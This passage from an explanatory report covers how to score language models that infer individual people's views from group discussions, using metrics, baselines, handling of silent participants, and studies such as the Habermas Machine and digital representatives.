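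Error on change needs more care. The residents' answers moved by −1, +3, +1 and 0. If the model is given their pre-survey answers, its error on change equals its error on the post-survey, because the same starting number is subtracted from both the predicted and the actual post-survey answer. Error on change adds information only when the model also has to infer the starting view. Its errors on the two surveys can then cancel or add up. A model that is 1 point too high on both gets every change right, while one that is 1 point too high before and 1 point too low after is off by 2. The measured changes are also noisy, as the earlier reliability example showed, so it is worth reporting separately how often the model gets the direction right for people whose answers changed a lot.

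Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model gives the probability that each resident would vote for the closure in a secret ballot. If it is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the residents to whom it gives an 80 per cent chance would vote for the closure. For ratings from 0 to 10, the model can give a range instead, and its 80 per cent ranges should contain the private answer about 80 per cent of the time. A mediator needs calibrated probabilities and ranges to decide whether to act on an inference about Ben or just ask him.

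If 60 per cent of residents support the closure, a model that gives every resident a 60 per cent chance of supporting it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling residents apart. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is lower, and therefore better, for a calibrated model that can tell them apart. The model that always predicts 60 per cent scores 0.24, while one that correctly gives half the residents a 90 per cent chance and the other half 30 per cent scores 0.15. Even a very good model should rarely give a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, because people's own inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict their answers.

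### Baselines

An error of 0.75 means little without a baseline. The table compares the model with three rules that ignore the conversation, all scored against the post-survey.

| Prediction | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dia | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's inference | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Each person's pre-survey answer | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.25 |
| The group's post-survey mean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
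| The mean of the other three members | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |

The group mean uses the answers that the model has to infer, so nobody could apply it in practice, but it is still a useful baseline. Predicting the same number for all four residents gives an error of at least 1.5, so a model with a lower error must have distinguished between them. Leaving the predicted person's answer out of the mean raises the error to 2.0. A fairer baseline would use the average from other groups that discussed the same plan.

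Repeating the pre-survey is usually harder to beat. This baseline's error is the average distance that people moved, so published opinion shifts show how strong it is. In *DeliberationBench*, people's ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. The shifts in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* were 0.73 to 0.79 on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The residents' 1.25 is therefore typical, and a model has to come within about a point of people's answers to beat a rule that ignores the discussion. But most real meetings don't begin with a questionnaire, so a model that never saw the pre-survey can still be useful even if it loses to this baseline.

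A demographic baseline predicts each answer from facts such as age, job and housing. It shows how much of a model's score could come from stereotypes, such as guessing that a shopkeeper opposes the closure. Researchers can fit a regression on other groups or give a language model only the participant's demographic profile. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses such profiles for America in One Room, with 13 attributes per participant, including party, income, housing and marital status. It asks the model for the pre- and post-survey answers separately, without showing it the first answer, because participants also filled in the second survey without seeing their earlier answers, though people can remember what they wrote.

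The most direct way to measure what the conversation contributes is to compare the same model's scores with and without the transcript, keeping the instructions the same. The run without the transcript also catches a model that remembers how a well-known poll turned out. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark with 54 participants, made this comparison using transcripts of individuals. With the transcripts, GPT-4o's accuracy on people's current beliefs rose from 58 to 75 per cent, and its average error on how they updated those beliefs fell from 1.70 to 1.29. Transcripts from a different topic barely helped, with an accuracy of 59 per cent.

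Even this doesn't rule out stereotyping, because a transcript also contains facts about people. If Ben mentions his shop, the model can apply the stereotype, and the resulting gain will look like an understanding of what he said. A further run could test for this by keeping what the residents reveal about their lives and cutting everything they say about the closure.

### Silence, abstentions and missing answers

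Dia said nothing, so the model might reasonably decline to make a prediction for her. Its error on the other three people would be 0.67, slightly lower than before, but it would cover only 75 per cent of the group. Any baseline must then be scored on the same three people, because otherwise a model could win by skipping everyone who is hard to predict.

Another option is to fill the gap with a default. If Dia gets the group mean of 6, the model's overall error becomes 1.0, so the model is penalized for declining here. Researchers can also rank the inferences by the model's confidence and recalculate the error after dropping the least confident quarter, then the least confident half. If the error doesn't fall, the confidence ratings don't track accuracy. It helps to count the cases where the model declines and human readers also marked "cannot be inferred" separately from those where the readers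 found the person's view plain.

Missing survey answers are a different problem because there is nothing to check the model's inference against. People who skip the final form may be unusual. For example, someone who storms out of the discussion has a strong view but doesn't complete the post-survey. If Dia had left hers blank, her answer could have been anything from 0 to 10, so the model's average error could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 1.75. With many groups and few blanks, that range of errors becomes narrow enough to report.

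*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows that how a study treats silent people can change its result a great deal. The human data came from online groups working on a logic puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Shao calculated how often the groups ended in full agreement under four scoring rules.

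| Whose answers count | Groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Everyone's, using the last recorded choice of people who dropped out of the discussion | 24.0% |
| Only answers that people submitted (98 groups) | 52.0% |
| Only those of people who posted | 57.0% |
| Everyone's, but only in the 45 groups where all members posted | 51.1% |

Shao then replayed the discussions with language-model agents, each starting from a real participant's first answer. Under the first rule, across all 100 groups, the agents' rate of agreement was 62 percentage points higher than people's in one mode and 72 points higher in another. In the groups where everyone had posted, the gaps were 34 and 44 points. The agents still agreed too readily, but around 40 per cent of the apparent excess came from the scoring.

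Filling in a missing post-survey with the person's pre-survey answer, the survey equivalent of the first rule, would be a bad choice here because it would give the copying baseline a perfect score on everyone who left early.

### Why members of a group are not independent cases

The four residents took part in the same conversation, so the model's errors about them tend to be correlated. If its predictions don't reflect that the group has moved on to a Sunday trial, they may be wrong for all four. The residents also influence one another, which makes their answers more alike than those of strangers.

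Forty groups of four therefore provide less information than 160 separate people. If errors within a group correlate at 0.2, the variance of the average error grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 160 people provide as much information as 100 independent people. A researcher who ignored this would report a margin of error about a fifth too small, and could conclude that one model is better than another when the difference is due to chance.

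One remedy is the group bootstrap, which Shao uses. It draws 40 groups at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the margin of error. Because the method keeps whole groups together, it also accounts for people who answered several questions. To compare a model with a baseline, researchers should first calculate the difference within each group, since a difficult conversation makes the model's task harder without affecting a baseline that doesn't use it.

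If all 40 groups discuss the same closure, the result may hold only for that closure. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets both the average and the effect of the system version being tested vary by participant and by question.

### The Habermas Machine

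The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, is probably the closest working system to one that infers individual preferences and has private answers to check them against. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). A session took about an hour and covered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

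Participants first rated their position on each question and how important it was to them. They then had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and these opinions averaged 65 words. The machine drafted several group statements from the opinions, and each person rated and ranked the drafts. Participants privately wrote criticisms of the winning draft, and the machine produced revised statements for them to rate and rank. At the end of the session, everyone rated position and importance again. The public data therefore include before-and-after ratings of position and of importance, which is one part of a stake.

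The machine chooses a statement through a simulated election. One language model writes 16 candidates. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them, based on the question, that person's opinion and, in the later round, their criticism. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the resulting statements.

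The predicted rankings are inferences about individuals, and the ground truth for them is the participants' real rankings. Bakker and colleagues, who built a forerunner of the machine, scored a similar predictor by how often it correctly picked which of two statements a participant had preferred. It beat all six naive rules they compared it with, including always choosing the longer statement and choosing the one that shared the most words with the participant's opinion.

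Their quality control made the test easier than it would be at a meeting. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings agreed too little, which left 69 per cent of participants in the evaluation. They also excluded pairs of statements that a person had rated equally. Both steps are reasonable ways to remove noise, but a mediator at a meeting has to work with people who answer inconsistently, and it often most needs to understand those who are torn between two plans.

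Another of their tests resembles a run without the transcript. The system wrote some statements from the opinions of only three or four of a group's five members. The members it left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, although they thought it about as well written. The system was evidently using what particular people had written, not just producing statements that anyone might like.

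Tessler and colleagues also estimated people's positions from their written opinions. They used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers and, for each proposal, drew a line from the numbers for a sentence rejecting it to the numbers for a sentence supporting it. Each opinion's place along that line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's private rating from before the discussion. That is a good result for such a crude method, and a current language model would probably do better.

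This is still much easier than inferring Ben's position from what he said at the street meeting. The participants had just rated their position when they wrote a paragraph on exactly that question for a mediator, and they probably wrote "I think" far more often than "I can live with it." They never talked to one another, so nobody had to disagree with a landlord, give way to keep the peace or compete for a turn. The instructions also asked everyone to write at least ten words, so nobody was as quiet as Dia.

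The pre-survey is the better test of how well the mediator infers people's opinions, because the mediator helped to shape the later answers. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in separate groups whose members rated one another's written opinions without a mediator. Groups converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

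### Digital representatives

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging a model of a person by its effect on the group's outcome. They trained language models to write a participant's criticism of the draft statement, then had the mediator revise the draft using the model's criticism instead of the participant's. The model counts as a good representative if the resulting statement suits the participants as well as the one based on the real criticism.

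They argue that copying a person's words is the wrong target. It is too strict, because two differently worded criticisms may lead to the same revision, and it can also be too lenient, because small differences may grow over several rounds. So they compare payoffs, where the payoff g(s) is how much a participant would agree with group statement s. The score is the difference between g for the statement based on the participant's real criticism and g for the one based on the model's, averaged over the participants the model replaced.

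The data came from 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants, and 330 of the discussions were held back for evaluation. Models without special training made the statements significantly worse for the people they represented, while trained models made them little or no worse. One example shows the effect of training and model size. A participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, made nearly the same point, while the smaller one, with 1 billion, only praised the draft.

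No participant judged the substitute statements. A second model estimated the payoffs, and a third compared the statements with the originals. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test.

The standard also depends on how the group makes its decision. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest, so replacing one person's words with a poor imitation made only a modest difference. Suppose the residents will agree on a Sunday trial whatever Dia thinks. A representative that portrays her as an enthusiast would produce the same outcome as an accurate one and get full marks without mentioning her garage. Checking it against her private answers would expose the mistake.

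Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, point out that people simulated in this kind of research cannot see or correct what a model does in their name. Their own platform lets AI agents deliberate for absent users, who can edit anything their agent has written. The agents seem to need this correction, because opinions they wrote from a stored profile were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues treat variety as a rough sign of faithful representation and say it is imperfect. A short private survey of the users would be a more direct check.

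### Predicting how people update their beliefs

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use scoring similar to the street test's, but in a different setting. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with three statements, one each about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, people read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then tried to predict each person's second rating from the same comments, the person's first rating and familiarity with the topic, and a profile of demographic and personality details.

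| Model | Average signed difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 |

A signed average error is not enough to score a model, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest signed average of the six models but the second-largest error, because its estimates were too high for some people and too low for others. Stronger models are now available, but capability was a poor guide to accuracy among these six, since a lightweight Gemini model did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

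On a scale from 0 to 10, the errors would be about 1.6 to 2.3. It's unclear whether that is better than predicting that everyone keeps their first answer, because the paper's main text doesn't say how much answers changed on average. It does report that people left their answers unchanged more often than the models predicted, which suggests that predicting no change would do well. Pohl and colleagues have released the data, so anyone can calculate the average change.

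The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many neutral answers. When they ranked comments by how convincing a person had found them, they did about as well as guessing, with an average τ between −0.04 and 0.02 against people's own rankings. Without the real first ratings, none of the six models reproduced either the first or the second set of answers.

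Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect. Pohl and colleagues conclude that these details contribute little, which fits the weak link between most of them and how people in the study changed their minds. But they tested the removal on three models using the signed difference, which can stay near zero while individual errors grow, so absolute error would have been the better measure.

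The wording of a statement could also affect the result. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. When the statement was that everyone should receive a basic income, Gemini's simulated people lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments, compared with 0.05 when it was negated. Real people moved by similar amounts with either wording. Anyone scoring a model on the street closure should therefore run it with both "close the street" and "keep the street open", and check that the inferences agree.

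Participants in this study read strangers' comments instead of holding a discussion, and the models were given nothing the participants had written. The errors therefore measure how well the models predict private answers, not how well they read a transcript.

### When accurate guesses distort the group

A model's inferences can be close to everyone's answers and still mislead a mediator. In the street example, the model's average error against the post-survey is only 0.75, and it ranks the residents correctly. But its lowest inference is 5, the midpoint, so a mediator would conclude that nobody opposes the closure, even though Dia does.

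Models optimized for a small average error tend to understate disagreement. If the transcript leaves open whether a resident is at 2, 5 or 8, the safest guess is 5. A model that predicts the middle for every such resident will have a fairly small error, but its predictions will omit most of the disagreement. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a related conflict, in which changes that bring simulated answers closer to individuals' own can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

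*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem on online platforms where thousands of people submit proposals and vote on one another's. Nobody can read them all, so some platforms predict the missing votes. In the paper's example, 75 per cent of the predictions are right, but a proposal's approval still falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

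Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen, Dia and Eli each vote on four proposals, and a model predicts 15 of the 20 votes correctly. Four of the five people support the Sunday trial. If two of the model's five errors are supporters of the trial whom it counts as opponents, it puts approval at two in five instead of four in five. The one plan that the group could have agreed on then appears to lack majority support.

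Lequeu and colleagues compared several prediction methods on 14 consultations, four of which they released themselves, with nearly 90,000 participants and a million votes. They measured accuracy on votes they had held back, along with three kinds of damage to the overall pattern:

- Approval: how often a proposal's predicted approval fell within the margin of error of the votes that people had cast on it.
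- Consensus: how far predicted approval was from real approval in whichever group of participants, such as supporters of one political side, the model got most wrong.
- Communities: whether people who had voted alike still formed the same clusters once the model had filled in the gaps.

Accuracy explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the first measure, 13 per cent in the second (for political groups) and 14 per cent in the third. The most accurate method ranked fifth or sixth on all three. The approval measure assumes that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't, so a low score may partly reflect who happened to see the proposal. The consensus measure avoids this assumption by using the held-back votes, but even the best method on that measure was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points for the worst-predicted group.

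Although these methods mostly worked from patterns in people's other votes and the text of the proposals, without any conversation, the lesson also applies to a mediator. Along with the error for each person, researchers should report whether the model got the number of opponents right, how spread out its inferences were compared with the real answers, and its largest error for any one person.

### The study that is still missing

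No published study appears to have scored a model's reading of each speaker in a live group discussion against that speaker's confidential answers. The studies described here include parts of this design. The Habermas Machine study collected private answers and made predictions for individuals, but it had no open discussion. Pohl and colleagues scored at the individual level but used nothing the participants said or wrote. The DEBATE benchmark includes group chat and private ratings, but it tested whether models could play the participants.

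Among live discussions, Shaping Our Future comes closest to allowing this kind of scoring. Goyal and colleagues analysed it by group, but they could separate the survey answers of people who had spoken on an item from those of people who had not, so links between individual speakers and their questionnaires must exist. A researcher with access to those links could have a model infer each speaker's position, then compare its error with the error from using the pre-survey answers as predictions and from running the model without the transcript. Resampling the 116 groups would give a margin of error.
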